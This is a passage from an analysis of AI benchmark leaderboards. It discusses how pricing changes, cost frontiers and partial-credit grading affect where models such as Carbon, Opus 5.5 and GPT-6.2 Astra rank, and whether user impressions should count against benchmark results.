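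That estimate is still above Carbon's $16, so a cheaper model probably displaced Carbon. GPT-6.2 Sol is a good candidate. It costs $2 for input and $10 for output, and Artificial Analysis found that it matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. At the same ratio, Sol would cost about $8 on GDPx. Cost ratios can change a lot between benchmarks, as they did for Carbon and Opus 5.5, but Sol would still be cheaper than Carbon at nearly twice that cost.

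The Intelligence Index shows a similar change. On November 17, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on its cost frontier, so Carbon was not on it. At their highest effort settings, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59, the opposite of their order on GDPx. The end of Google's discount doesn't affect this result because Artificial Analysis had compared the two models at standard prices.

SemiAnalysis published its new frontier, which no longer includes Carbon, five days before Carbon's price doubled. If the chart used the introductory price, Carbon has since moved further from the frontier, but if it used the standard price, Carbon's position hasn't changed.

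A model that has left the overall frontier can still be a good choice for some jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra is weak in software engineering, so other models may be better choices there. Opus 5.5 may still be on the frontier in some of the three domains it led at launch.

### A second ranking with partial credit

The alternative leaderboard in the November update, like the one at launch, leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. It also gives partial credit in finance and legal.

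The change in grading could affect the order as much as the missing domains do. With eight domains left, finance and legal make up a quarter of the score. Suppose two models do equally well in the other six domains and neither fully completes a finance or legal task. If one earns 40% partial credit in those two domains and the other earns 20%, they finish 5 points apart, whereas all-or-nothing grading would leave them tied. A model could therefore rise in this ranking because its incomplete contracts earn more partial credit, even if filters had never lowered its score.

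Kan and colleagues name OpenAI as the leader on both rankings. Many users on X disagreed, criticizing GPT-6.2 Astra and praising Neon, which some called the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues reply that most of these users don't work on problems hard enough to show differences between the strongest models, and that their opinions mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to use. They agree that OpenAI's new models are extremely unpleasant to use.

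The reply is plausible, since everyday requests rarely resemble GDPx tasks. But at launch SemiAnalysis had welcomed the agreement between its shorter ranking and its staff's impressions. If those impressions counted as evidence, impressions that conflict with the benchmark should count too. An unpleasant model may also cause practical problems, because someone has to give it instructions, read its explanations and correct its work.
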